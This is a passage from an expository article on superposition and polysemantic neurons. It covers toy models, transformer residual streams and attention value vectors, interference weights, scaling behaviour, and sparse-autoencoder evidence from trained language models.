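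Sharing neurons makes the outputs less accurate. Shi and colleagues report that the fourth-power network's outputs average about 0.81 of the correct value. If its readout is close to the best linear one apart from a scale factor, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found, the squared errors on those 100 inputs add up to roughly 69 instead of 50. But they are spread over 10,000 outputs, so a typical false reading is only about 0.08. By any measure that allows small errors on every output, the network computes 100 functions with 50 neurons.

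### Polysemantic neurons by chance

In all these networks, neurons are polysemantic because there are too few of them. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) shows that random starting weights can also make neurons polysemantic, even when there are enough for every feature to have its own.

Their network is like the original toy model, with a linear hidden layer, but training also penalises the sum of the absolute hidden activations. The penalty is 1 for a feature stored along (1, 0) and 1.41 for one stored along the rotated direction (0.71, 0.71), so it favours directions along the axes. The penalty shrinks every weight at the same rate, whereas the reconstruction error makes weights grow in proportion to their size. Large weights therefore grow and small ones vanish, until each feature relies on a single neuron, usually the one for which its weight was largest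 at the start.

With m neurons, two features start out with the same strongest neuron with probability 1/m. If their weights have the same sign, they interfere and one of them has to move. If the signs are opposite, which happens half the time, they form an antipodal pair and stay. Since n features form about n²/2 pairs, the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about

n² / (4m)

Experiments with 256 features matched this formula, which predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 neurons and still predicts 4 in a layer of 4,096. The expected number falls below one only when the layer has more than 16,384 neurons.

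The training inputs contained one active feature at a time, so antipodal pairs caused no errors. If the two features in a pair sometimes occurred together, the resulting errors would push the network to separate them, and fewer shared neurons would probably remain. That pressure would be weak for features that rarely occur together. Lecomte and colleagues also identify noise in the neurons as a possible cause of this sharing.

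Elhage and colleagues had suggested the same kind of penalty as an easy way to remove superposition from toy models, although it raises the loss. The network drops features that aren't important enough to outweigh the penalty on their activations. Penalizing activations can therefore remove superposition as a source of polysemantic neurons but introduce another source.

### Training towards monosemantic neurons

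The starting weights can also help. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained networks to recover 512 features, with eight active on average, from a random projection into 64 dimensions. The input was already in superposition. They placed a layer of ReLU neurons, usually 1,024, between the input and the output, so there were more neurons than features.

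Networks trained with different learning rates reached nearly the same loss with very different neurons. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two. Jermyn and colleagues switched on each feature alone and counted a neuron as monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response.

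The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, and the polysemantic ones had positive biases. The negative bias lets a monosemantic neuron filter out interference, much as an output of the original toy model does. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started training with biases of around −1. At first no neuron fired, so the error provided no signal for learning. A mild penalty on the biases slowly moved them towards zero until neurons began to fire. They switched this penalty off for the second half of training. Across the learning rates they tried, this method reliably produced mostly monosemantic networks with slightly lower losses.

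Even these networks kept about 64 highly polysemantic neurons, matching the number of input dimensions. Together these neurons computed a roughly linear function of the input, which adjusted the network's confidence in its other readings. Where a feature had two monosemantic neurons, the pair worked together, first separating readings that were probably real from those that were probably interference, then recovering the strength of the real ones.

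The method works only while inputs have fewer active features than dimensions, which here means that each feature is active less than one time in eight. When the task was to compute absolute values, training needed a high learning rate or a weaker weight penalty as well as negative starting biases. On that task, the more monosemantic networks had lower losses.

The larger obstacle is computation, since giving every feature its own neuron takes at least as many neurons as features, and each neuron adds computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the computation by making the network sparse, but this raised the loss substantially. Elhage and colleagues suggested mixture-of-experts models, which divide their neurons into blocks and run only a few blocks on each input. Such a model can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation, so its features should have less need to share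 neurons.

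## The residual stream and value vectors as bottlenecks

Neurons in a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, pass information to each other through a vector with far fewer dimensions than there are neurons. This bottleneck would remain even if every feature had its own neuron. No nonlinearity acts on the vector's coordinates separately, so it resembles the linear hidden layer of the original toy model. This is the main reason researchers apply the toy model to transformers. *Theory of Deep Learning*, a set of course notes, uses the toy model's equation, h = x_1 W_1 + … + x_n W_n, to describe the vector.

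### A channel that every layer shares

A transformer splits a text into tokens and keeps one vector for each token's position. The vector starts as an embedding of the token, and each layer adds to it in two steps. First, attention heads bring in information from other positions. Then a block of neurons, called an MLP, computes new features from what is now at each position. The running total is the residual stream. After L layers, it is the sum of the starting vector h_0 and everything the layers have added:

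h_L = h_0 + Σ_{l=1}^{L} (attention output of layer l + MLP output of layer l)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. The stream has 768 dimensions in the language model GPT-2 small. Each neuron takes the dot product of the stream with 768 input weights, adds a bias and applies a nonlinear function. It then multiplies its 768 output weights by the result and adds them to the stream. If an earlier neuron has output weights w and a later one has input weights r, the dot product r · w measures how strongly the earlier neuron affects the later one, however many layers lie between them. The paper calls these dot products virtual weights.

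An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the layers before and the layers after each contain 100 times as many neurons in total as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues call activations that sit between larger ones "bottleneck activations" and expect them to be unusually hard to interpret.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 3,072 neurons and 12 attention heads that produce 64 numbers each. Halfway through the network, the count is:

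| | Number | Per dimension of the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the first six layers | 18,432 | 24 |
| Numbers produced by heads in the first six layers | 4,608 | 6 |
| Neurons in the last six layers | 18,432 | 24 |
| Tokens in the vocabulary | about 50,000 | about 65 |

At most 768 of the 18,432 earlier neurons can have output weights at right angles to one another, so many of them must overlap. But the number of features in the stream is unknown and may not exceed 768, because many neurons may contribute to the same feature and some of their outputs may matter only to the next layer or two. The model may also free up room during the computation. The 2021 paper reports that some neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, so they seem to read something from the stream and subtract it.

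The residual stream can fit token embeddings more easily than their number suggests. Each position has only one input token, so two token embeddings are never active there together. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found that in larger models the embeddings are concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, leaving most of the stream for other information.

### Following a value vector

An attention head passes information through a much narrower bottleneck. Let x_j be the residual stream at position j. The head first multiplies it by a table of weights W_V with 64 rows and 768 columns, which gives a value vector of 64 numbers:

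v_j = W_V x_j

It then computes attention weights A_ij, which determine how much position i takes from each position j. They are never negative and add up to 1 for each i. The head uses them to average the value vectors:

r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

Finally, it multiplies r_i by a second table, W_O, with 768 rows and 64 columns, and adds the result to the stream at position i.

An attention head moves information between positions according to its attention weights, and the product W_O W_V determines what it moves. This product is a 768-by-768 matrix with rank at most 64. The stream can therefore change along at least 704 independent directions without affecting the value vector, and everything the head writes lies in a 64-dimensional subspace. Because there is no nonlinearity between W_V and W_O, the value vector has no privileged basis.

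Everything a head carries has to share these 64 dimensions. Many heads copy tokens, raising the probability that a token from earlier in the text will appear again. In a one-layer model that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads seemed to do this. A head that can copy any token has to distinguish about 50,000 of them in 64 dimensions. In slightly larger models, the researchers often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words.

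Two random directions of length 1 have a typical overlap of 0.125 in the 64 dimensions of a value vector, compared with 0.036 in the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. If ten features are active at value 1, the typical interference is about 0.40 in the value vector and 0.11 in the residual stream. A head's W_V can reduce this interference by keeping most features out of the value vector.

Averaging over positions adds another source of interference. Suppose each of the 50,000 tokens has a random direction of length 1 in the value vector. If the head attends to a single position, that token's reading is 1, and the highest reading for any other token is about 0.5. If it attends equally to two positions, the two tokens that are present read about 0.5 and the highest false reading is about 0.35. With four positions, both numbers are about 0.25, so the readings no longer reliably show which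 tokens were there. A head can thus identify one token out of 50,000 quite easily, but only if it concentrates its attention. (Trained directions aren't random, and a head that only needs the general topic of a passage may do well to average over many tokens.)

Some newer models have even less room because they use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same value vectors. Each value vector then has to contain the information that all of those heads use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists grouped-query attention as a feature of Llama 3.

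### The other kind of value vector

Researchers also use "value vector" for part of an MLP. In 2021, Geva and colleagues described MLPs as memories in which each neuron's input weights act as a key and its output weights as the value. If neuron a has activation s_a and output weights u_a, the MLP adds

s_1 u_1 + s_2 u_2 + …

to the stream, plus a constant bias. In GPT-2 small, this kind of value vector has 768 numbers instead of 64 and doesn't depend on the input. Only the strength s_a does.

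The sum has the same form as the toy model's hidden layer, with neurons in place of features. The vectors can overlap for two reasons. One is that a single layer adds 3,072 vectors to a stream with only 768 dimensions. If the vectors have equal length, their typical overlap is at least 0.031, by the Welch bound from the section on capacity.

Features may also share neurons. Suppose one feature activates neurons 1 and 2 equally, and another activates neurons 1 and 3 equally. Their directions in the stream are u_1 + u_2 and u_1 + u_3. Even if the three value vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, these sums have a cosine similarity of 1/2, because both contain u_1. A polysemantic neuron can therefore cause overlap in the residual stream even when the stream has plenty of room.

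### Matching the parts

| Toy model | Residual stream | Value vector of an attention head |
|---|---|---|
| Input features x | Features that the embedding, neurons and heads have computed so far | Features in the stream at the source position |
| Feature directions W | Output weights of earlier parts | Feature directions in the stream, multiplied by W_V |
| Hidden layer h | The stream at one position | The 64 numbers, averaged over positions |
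| Readout W^T | Input weights of later parts | W_O, then the input weights of later parts |
| Bias and ReLU | Bias and activation function of later neurons | The same, after the head has written to the stream |
| Weighted reconstruction error | Error in predicting the next token | The same |

A neuron that reads the residual stream is the closest match to an output of the toy model. Both compute a dot product, add a bias and apply a function such as the ReLU (GPT-2 uses a smoothed version). The neuron's bias can therefore also filter out small amounts of interference.

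### Where the match is loose

The toy model has one readout, which uses the same weights as the writing step and must recover every feature. In a transformer, many components read from the residual stream, each with its own weights, and each uses only some of the features there. Interference therefore depends on how much a component's input weights overlap with the directions of features it doesn't use. Two features can overlap heavily without harm if no later component reads one of them, or if later components' input weights barely overlap with the direction the two features share.

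The objective also differs. The toy model is penalized whenever it fails to reproduce a feature, but a transformer's loss depends only on its predictions. The "importance" of a feature in a transformer therefore depends on what the rest of the network does with it, rather than being a fixed weight.

Transformers also differ from the toy model by normalising the residual stream. Before most layers read the stream, they subtract the average of its coordinates and rescale the result to a standard length. Elhage and colleagues ignore this step in their 2021 paper because, apart from the rescaling, it can be merged into the neighbouring weights. However, the scale factor depends on everything in the stream, so even orthogonal features can affect each other, which they never do in the toy model. Suppose a neuron reads a feature along a direction of length 1 and has a bias of −0.5, and that normalisation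 rescales the stream to length 1. If only this feature is active, its reading is 1 and the neuron outputs 0.5. If an equally strong, orthogonal feature is also active, the stream has length √2 before rescaling, so the reading falls to 0.71 and the output to 0.21. With three such additional features, the reading is 0.5 and the neuron outputs 0.

The training method can also make some axes special. Rotating the stream and all the weights that use it leaves the network's output unchanged, but it can change how training proceeds. Adam, a common optimiser, divides the step for each weight by the size of that weight's recent gradients. If the first gradient is (3, 0.1), Adam moves equally along both axes, in the direction (1, 1). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (2.05, 2.19). Adam again moves along (1, 1), but this is (1.41, 0) in the original axes. In 2023, Elhage,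 Lasenby and Olah studied why individual coordinates of the residual stream often behave unusually in trained transformers, and tentatively attributed this to Adam. Feature directions in a real residual stream may therefore tend to align with certain axes, even though the architecture does not favour any.

### Features spread over several heads

The toy model receives a random set of features, but an attention head partly determines which features share its value vector by where it attends. Attention also adds a restriction, because the value vector at a position doesn't depend on which later position will receive it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found that this causes errors in one-layer models. If a head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in", and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", it also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because "in" and "at" receive the same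 value vector from "keep".

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) describes small one-layer transformers trained on random tokens with some patterns of this kind added. When there were more incompatible patterns than heads, the networks spread each pattern over at least two heads, which is called attention-head superposition.

Two heads can handle three patterns. Suppose, for example, that "keep … on" should also lead to "going". When the first head attends to "keep", it adds 1 to the score for "mind", −1 to "bay" and 0.75 to "going". The second head adds −1, 1 and 0.75 to those scores, respectively.

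| Current word | Heads that attend to "keep" | Score for "mind" | Score for "bay" | Score for "going" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | first | 1 | −1 | 0.75 |
| at | second | −1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| on | both | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

The correct word has the highest score in every row, although "going" gets an unwanted 0.75 in the first two. Someone who studied only the first head would see it promote both "mind" and "going", but not what determines which one scores higher.

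Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports a version closer to the original toy model. The researchers made up five "attentional features", each with its own sparse attention pattern A_i and its own sparse table O_i for reading and writing information. The network had to imitate all five with two heads. It learned a table W with two rows and five columns, and used it to mix both the patterns and the reading-and-writing tables. Let X be the residual stream, with one column for each position. If we multiply out this set-up, the network's output is

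ReLU(Σ_i Σ_j (W_i · W_j) O_j X A_i^T)

This is the toy model's overlap matrix again. Terms with i = j move the right information to the right place. The other terms are interference, in which the network moves feature j's information along feature i's routes. The five columns of W formed a regular arrangement that strongly resembled those in the original toy model. When the tables O_i were dense instead of sparse, the researchers tended not to see superposition.

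Evidence for this also comes from trained language models. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a wide network to imitate attention layers in an 18-layer transformer. The network detects each of 100,000 learned features at one position and moves it to another, using a weighted combination of the original heads' attention patterns. When each feature could use only one head, the network usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. The features also attended more often between apparently unrelated tokens.

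He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced attention layers with thousands of simpler heads that each write along a single direction. In Pythia-160M, a small language model with 12 heads per layer, they used about 6,000 simpler heads per layer, with 64 active at each token. About a quarter of the simpler heads were spread over several of the original heads. One, which predicts "you" when the same phrase has appeared before, was split almost equally between two original heads.

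These results show that single heads are often the wrong unit to study, but they are weaker evidence that a layer represents more attentional features than it has heads. Twelve features mixed across twelve heads would also be spread out, just as rotated features make neurons polysemantic without superposition. The researchers also chose the number of learned features in both experiments, so that number doesn't establish how many the layer represents.

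Attention features can also span several layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on value vectors from layers 4 and 10, first separately and then together. The joint autoencoder needed roughly half as many active features for the same accuracy, which suggests the two layers carry much of the same information.

Neurons and the residual stream can also represent information jointly. In a one-layer model trained to have few active neurons, Anthropic found a neuron that responded to "it's", to "and/" and to phrases such as "many of". No other neuron distinguished these cases, but the model still made sensible predictions for each because the stream contained other information about the text. Counting the features within one layer would miss this joint representation.

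### When one direction is not enough

Both the toy model and its application to transformers assume that each feature is a number along a direction. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, collects cases that don't fit this assumption well. For example, language models place years in history along a curve, as they do the position of a character in a line of text.

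Goodfire also trained a small network to predict images of a car in a valley. The network's activations for different car positions lay along a curve. When the researchers moved an activation along the curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly over the hill. When they moved it in a straight line between two points on the curve, the image became garbled or the car jumped to another place. No single direction represents the car's position, even though the position is a single number.

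Curves like this affect how many features we count. In a language model, Goodfire found a curve that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore". A sparse autoencoder described it with 23 features, including features for words beginning with "Hor" or "Port". Someone who counted these as independent features sharing a few dimensions would see superposition, but they might be better described as one quantity represented along a curve.

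Researchers can use the toy model to study such cases by changing its inputs. In the 2023 update, Anthropic arranged many features around a circle and activated neighbouring ones together, as if they were responding to the angle of a line. In very preliminary results, the network seemed to divide the continuous circle into a smaller number of discrete directions, though the researchers warned that some of this might be a failure of training. So even cleanly separated directions could represent a continuous quantity.

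Attention may also move several directions at once. Jermyn and colleagues grouped features with similar attention patterns and found a smooth range of group sizes. They had expected two kinds of behaviour, with attention moving one direction for simple word patterns and many for general copying. If this finding is right, a value vector can hold anything from a single feature to a large part of the residual stream.

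A model can use different activation strengths of one neuron to represent unrelated features. Anthropic trained a one-layer model in which only the neurons' outputs reached the final prediction, and strongly limited how many neurons could be active. One neuron fired weakly for personal pronouns and strongly for the "m" in "diplomacy". The model predicted words such as "was" when the neuron fired weakly and "acy" when it fired strongly. This training was deliberately extreme, so the example doesn't show that transformers normally do this.

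### Interference weights

Overlap also makes it harder to understand how features affect one another. Suppose an earlier neuron writes along w, and a later neuron reads along r to pick up something unrelated. If r · w is 0.1, the virtual weights show a connection between the two neurons, even though it isn't useful. Any two MLPs in GPT-2 small have 3,072 × 3,072, or about 9.4 million, virtual weights between them. Training can't set each one independently because they all pass through 768 dimensions.

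Olah and colleagues call the useless connections interference weights. These arise between features as well as neurons. Suppose a model needs a connection of strength 1 from feature i in one layer to feature j in a later one. According to Anthropic, features k and l then appear to have a connection equal to the overlap of k with i multiplied by the overlap of l with j. If both overlaps are 0.1, the apparent connection is only 0.01. If l is instead j itself, it is 0.1.

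These connections change the network's activations, and one hypothesis is that they contribute to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause large errors. But the connections don't help the network predict anything. If one could give every feature its own dimension and keep training, they should mostly disappear.

Olah, Turner and Conerly studied interference weights in the simple copying circuit described earlier. To find out which connections were useful, they removed them one at a time and measured how much the loss rose. Two partly trained networks had unrelated interference weights. After full training, the two networks' useful weights agreed perfectly, while their interference weights became more structured but still differed.

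The partly trained networks had weight distributions that resembled those from an earlier Anthropic study of a one-layer language model. That study measured how strongly features, such as one for Hebrew text, affect the score of each possible next token. The similarity suggests that real models also have interference weights, though nobody knows the correct weights for those models.

In the simple circuit, most useful weights are easy to recognise by their size. To make the problem more realistic, the researchers trained networks on the task

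y = ReLU(Ax + v)

where A is a sparse table of random positive weights and v is a constant of −0.1 for each output. The networks had 128 features, 16 dimensions and separate weights for writing and reading. Each feature was active 30% of the time. Useful and useless weights now overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them. The earlier study had seen the same kind of overlap for a feature that responds to text in base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits.

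An antipodal pair shows why size is a poor guide. Suppose a circuit has to double two features that share one dimension, with directions 1 and −1. A single weight of 2 does this for both. Written out between features, the connections are

| | To output 1 | To output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From feature 1 | 2 | −2 |
| From feature 2 | −2 | 2 |

The two connections of −2 are interference. They are as large as the useful ones, but removing them would only help, because a ReLU already removes their effect when only one feature is active, and they cause errors when both are. The example, adapted from an appendix by Olah and colleagues, also shows that one stored weight can serve two useful purposes, which makes it unclear how to divide a network's weights into separate parts.

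Testing every connection by removing it takes too much compute in large models. Two layers with ten million features each have 10¹⁴ possible connections, and Olah, Turner and Conerly worry that a full description may need billions of features. They therefore tried quicker measures in the toy model, such as a weight's size, its average effect, and how often it has any effect. These measures looked much more promising when judged by how much of the useful effect on the loss they recovered than by how many useful weights they found, because missing a weight that barely matters has little effect on the loss.

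They describe the work as very preliminary. They think researchers can probably ignore interference weights when working out what a model has learned to do, but they aren't fully convinced, and say the answer may determine whether people can understand a whole network from its weights. Their team has so far mostly avoided the problem by tracing how a model processes one input at a time. Most features are inactive on any one input, so the false connections from them have no effect.

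## Evidence of overlapping features in trained models

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a trained language model, so researchers can't compute its overlap matrix as they can for the toy model. Instead, they look for measurable consequences of superposition, such as the way a model's loss depends on its width, but other explanations often predict the same consequences.

### Two ways for loss to fall with width

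A language model's loss falls smoothly as the model gets larger, roughly as a power law. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) tested whether interference between features could produce this curve. They trained the toy model on up to 10,240 features, some much more common than others, and used weight decay to control the amount of superposition. Strong weight decay makes the network drop its rarer features, while a reversed version pushes every feature's vector towards a length of 1, so the network keeps them all.

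When superposition is weak, the network represents roughly the m most common features, and its loss comes from the ones it drops. Active features take values between 0 and 2, so their average squared value is 4/3, and the loss is about

L = (4/3) × (sum of p_i over the dropped features)

The loss follows a power law in the width m only if the feature frequencies also follow a power law. If the frequency p_i of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1 and far more features than dimensions, the loss is proportional to m^(−(α−1)). At α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%.

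When superposition is strong, the network represents every feature, and the loss comes from interference. The square of the overlap between two directions averages about 1/m, so the loss should be proportional to 1/m almost regardless of the feature frequencies. In the largest toy networks, the fitted exponents were 1.01 for frequencies that fall exponentially, 1.0 for a power law and 0.89 for a linear decline. Under the theory of critical width, the loss also halves when the width doubles, once the network represents all its features. When frequencies are very unequal (α above about 1.5), the loss falls faster than 1/m, roughly as m^(−2(α−1)). Liu and colleagues observed this but could explain it only in outline.

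### The output layers of language models

A language model's output layer contains one vector for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its vector with the final residual stream. If we treat each token as a feature, we can read its direction directly from the weights. Liu and colleagues did this for OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, four families of openly available models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters.

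Liu and colleagues found that every token had a vector of substantial length, and they concluded that the models are in the strong superposition regime. With at least 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, the vectors must overlap. But a nonzero vector doesn't show that the model represents a token well. The model converts scores into probabilities by comparing them, so a token with a zero vector would still receive some probability. The model therefore needs a nonzero vector just to lower a rare token's score, and Liu and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the strong superposition they found.

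They also found that the average squared overlap between token vectors falls roughly as 1/m, though the data were noisy and they didn't fit a line. More importantly, random directions have the same average squared overlap, so this result, like the Welch bound, doesn't distinguish a learned arrangement from an untrained one.

The losses themselves are better evidence. Liu and colleagues evaluated the models on four collections of text and fitted

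L = C/m^a + constant

with the same C and a for all models, and a separate constant for each combination of model family and text collection. The constants allow for the fact that no model can predict text perfectly. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. They also derived an exponent for the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to measure how loss depends on model size. There the loss falls as the number of parameters to the power 0.35, and the number of parameters grows as the width to the power 2.52. Multiplying the two gives 0.88 ± 0.06.

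Both numbers are close to the predicted value of 1. Under weak superposition, the loss would fall much more slowly as width increases. Token frequencies follow a power law with α close to 1, so the total frequency of the dropped tokens would be proportional to log(n/m). With 50,000 tokens, going from 768 to 1,536 dimensions would reduce the loss from dropped tokens by about 17%, whereas an exponent of 0.91 means a 47% reduction in the part of the loss that depends on width.

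This comparison assumes that the output layer accounts for the improvement. Wider models are usually deeper too, and the extra layers can compute more. Liu and colleagues argue that the loss due to limited depth probably falls at a similar rate, but they didn't measure it separately. They also mention an earlier theory in which loss falls as 1/m because wide networks average over many noisy copies of the same computation. They think this theory applies mainly to networks with excess capacity. A cleaner test would vary width while keeping depth fixed.

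### Rare tasks in small models

Wider models can also perform better because they drop fewer features. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained language models of the open OLMo design, with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with an invented task. In one version of the task, the model had to learn an arbitrary ordering of 100 tokens from comparisons between pairs. In another, it had to add the tokens as though they were numbers on a clock. They varied how often examples of the task appeared, from about a thousand per training batch to one every ten batches.

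Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks, and they could also answer examples they hadn't seen. For the ordering task, the researchers found a single direction in the residual stream that encoded each token's position in the order. Larger models developed this direction sooner.

Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to interference between training updates, rather than between features. In a small model, updates from ordinary text undo what the model has just learned from a rare example before it sees another. To test this, they delivered the same total number of examples in bunches with longer gaps between them, and the models learned the task less well. They also compared the update from ordinary text with the update that would most improve the ordering task. In a model with 20 million parameters, the cosine similarity between the two averaged 0.10 and varied widely. With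 a billion parameters, it stayed within about 0.02 of zero.

These measurements don't directly test whether feature directions overlap. The simplified model that Huang and colleagues use to explain their results has no superposition. Its hidden layer keeps m orthogonal directions, chosen by multiplying how common each task is by how much the direction contributes to it. This closely resembles the weak regime of Liu and colleagues. The two studies can both be right, because a model could give every token a direction and still fail to represent a rare skill. Together they suggest that a real model's loss comes from both interference and missing features, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

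### More recovered directions than dimensions

Sparse autoencoders provide the best-known evidence for superposition inside language models. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used them to extract interpretable directions from a one-layer transformer. Templeton and colleagues then applied the method to the middle of the residual stream in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from 2024. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million directions.

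Many of the directions had clear meanings. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the researchers had trained the autoencoders only on text. Adding more of a direction to the residual stream changed the model's output to match that direction's meaning. Fewer than 300 directions were active at a typical token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

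About 65% of the directions in the largest autoencoder never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves nearly 12 million that did. Anthropic didn't publish the model's width, but no known language model has a residual stream with anywhere near 12 million dimensions.

Some of these directions may not be separate features of the model, which weakens a case for superposition that would otherwise be overwhelming. The researchers chose the size of the autoencoder, and a larger one can divide a feature into finer pieces, as with the 23 features for a single curve of rhyming words. Dictionary learning can also find sensible directions without superposition, so several researchers have run the same method where there was little or nothing to find.

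### Autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting models' activations. A language model described each autoencoder direction based on text that activated it, then tried to use the description to identify which words in new examples had activated the direction.

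In many settings, the scores for random models were close to those for trained ones, especially among the larger models. For comparison, the researchers also replaced a token's embedding in a trained model with a new random vector every time the token appeared, and scores fell close to chance.

A possible explanation for this result is that even a random transformer gives each token a fixed vector, and tens of thousands of these vectors share a few hundred or a few thousand dimensions. The random network therefore has more directions than dimensions, and an autoencoder can find some of them. These directions come from the sparse structure of text rather than from training.

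Heap and colleagues found a difference that the standard scores don't capture. In trained models, directions in later layers respond to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represent more abstract properties. In random models, directions respond to only one or a few tokens at every depth. So a direction that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures is much better evidence of a learned feature than one that responds to a single word.

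### Directions kept close to random

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and restricted the autoencoder instead. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and used autoencoders with 73,728 directions for a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

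The restricted autoencoders scored close to ordinary ones on all four standard tests. They explained 79% of the variance, while ordinary ones explained 85%. They scored 0.87 versus 0.90 on how accurately written descriptions of their directions predicted the directions' activity, and 0.69 versus 0.72 on detecting a concept with a single direction. The fourth test measures whether one fact about a city, such as its country, can be changed without changing others. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 on it and the ordinary ones 0.72.

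A limit of 0.8 still allows a direction to turn by about 37°. A direction that starts at right angles to a feature can therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, far above the 0.02 typical of two random directions in 2,304 dimensions. When Korznikov and colleagues kept the directions fixed, the variance explained fell to 58%, and the score for editing facts fell to about 0.6. The autoencoder evidently gains a lot from learning its directions, but the standard tests barely distinguish a rough match from a good one.

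They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. When all features were equally common, three of the four kinds of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions. The fourth, which allows a fixed number of active directions per input, recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, the fourth recovered 43% and the other three only 7–9%, mostly those of the most common features.

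This is a demanding test. Ignoring constants, sparse optimisation needs a width of k log(n/k), or about 100 here, so even someone who knew the true directions would struggle to read the features. The test still shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well with the wrong directions. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

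### Directions that match a feature but don't detect it

An autoencoder can learn a feature's direction without detecting the feature. Bal trained autoencoders on a toy model that represents 22 features in eight dimensions. A good autoencoder had a closely matching direction for all 22, but two of those directions never became active when their features were present. In a poor autoencoder, this happened for 17 of the 22.

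Even a good autoencoder can fail to detect one feature of an antipodal pair. The usual test of a match ignores the sign, so a single direction can match both features. However, the autoencoder's activations can't be negative, so that direction becomes active for only one of them. Subtracting the direction from the hidden layer still produces the other feature, so a researcher could use it to add that feature to the network but not to find out whether the network was using it.

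Bal also tested 83 concepts on a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small. Only seven had a close match, and one of those failed in this way. A few directions were the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts. With so few close matches, the test gives little evidence of how common the problem is in language models.

### Estimating the amount of superposition

Shi and colleagues define the degree of superposition as the number of features per dimension that a chosen type of readout can recover to within a chosen error. That requires knowing the true features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose an estimate that uses only a sparse autoencoder's activations. They calculate each direction's share s_i of the total activation and count the number of effective features as

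F = e^H, where H = −Σ s_i log s_i

H is the entropy of the shares. Four equally active directions give F = 4. If one of the four has 97% of the activation and the others have 1% each, F is only 1.18, so rare features count for less than common ones. Dividing F by the width of the layer gives the estimate of superposition.

In toy models with 20 features and five dimensions, these estimates correlated at 0.94 with values calculated directly from the weights. For one MLP layer of Pythia-70M, in which 21,000 autoencoder directions were active, the paper's text gives 5,600 effective features, but a figure caption gives 10,000. Even the lower number is about 11 times the width.

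These absolute numbers depend heavily on the autoencoder. If its sparsity penalty is too weak, the count keeps rising as the autoencoder gets larger. The formula also does not account for the angles between directions, so splitting one feature into many raises the estimate just as adding real features would. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the estimate only to compare networks measured in the same way.

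One such comparison supports the toy model's finding that superposition depends on sparsity. Bereska and colleagues tested small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences, tasks that use the same features on nearly every input. As they narrowed the residual stream, the estimated number of effective features per dimension rose to one and then stopped rising, at about 12 dimensions for reversing and 10 for sorting. Narrower networks lost features and performed worse. The researchers think the lack of sparsity is the reason, but they didn't test this by making the features sparser.

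### Why overlap makes the toy model easy to fool

Adversarial examples offer a different kind of test. In the toy model, the weight from input j to output i is W_i · W_j. Suppose an attacker can change the whole list of inputs by a vector of length ε. The most effective attack on output i changes each input in proportion to its weight. If the ReLU isn't blocking the output, it changes by

ε √(Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²) = ε ‖W_i‖² / √D_i

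where D_i is the feature dimensionality. For directions of length 1, the squared error from the attack is therefore ε²/D_i. It's twice as large for a member of an antipodal pair as for a feature with its own dimension, and five times as large if five features share each dimension equally.

Elhage and colleagues attacked trained toy models in this way, using the feature whose attack did the most damage. The models' vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension, as the formula suggests.

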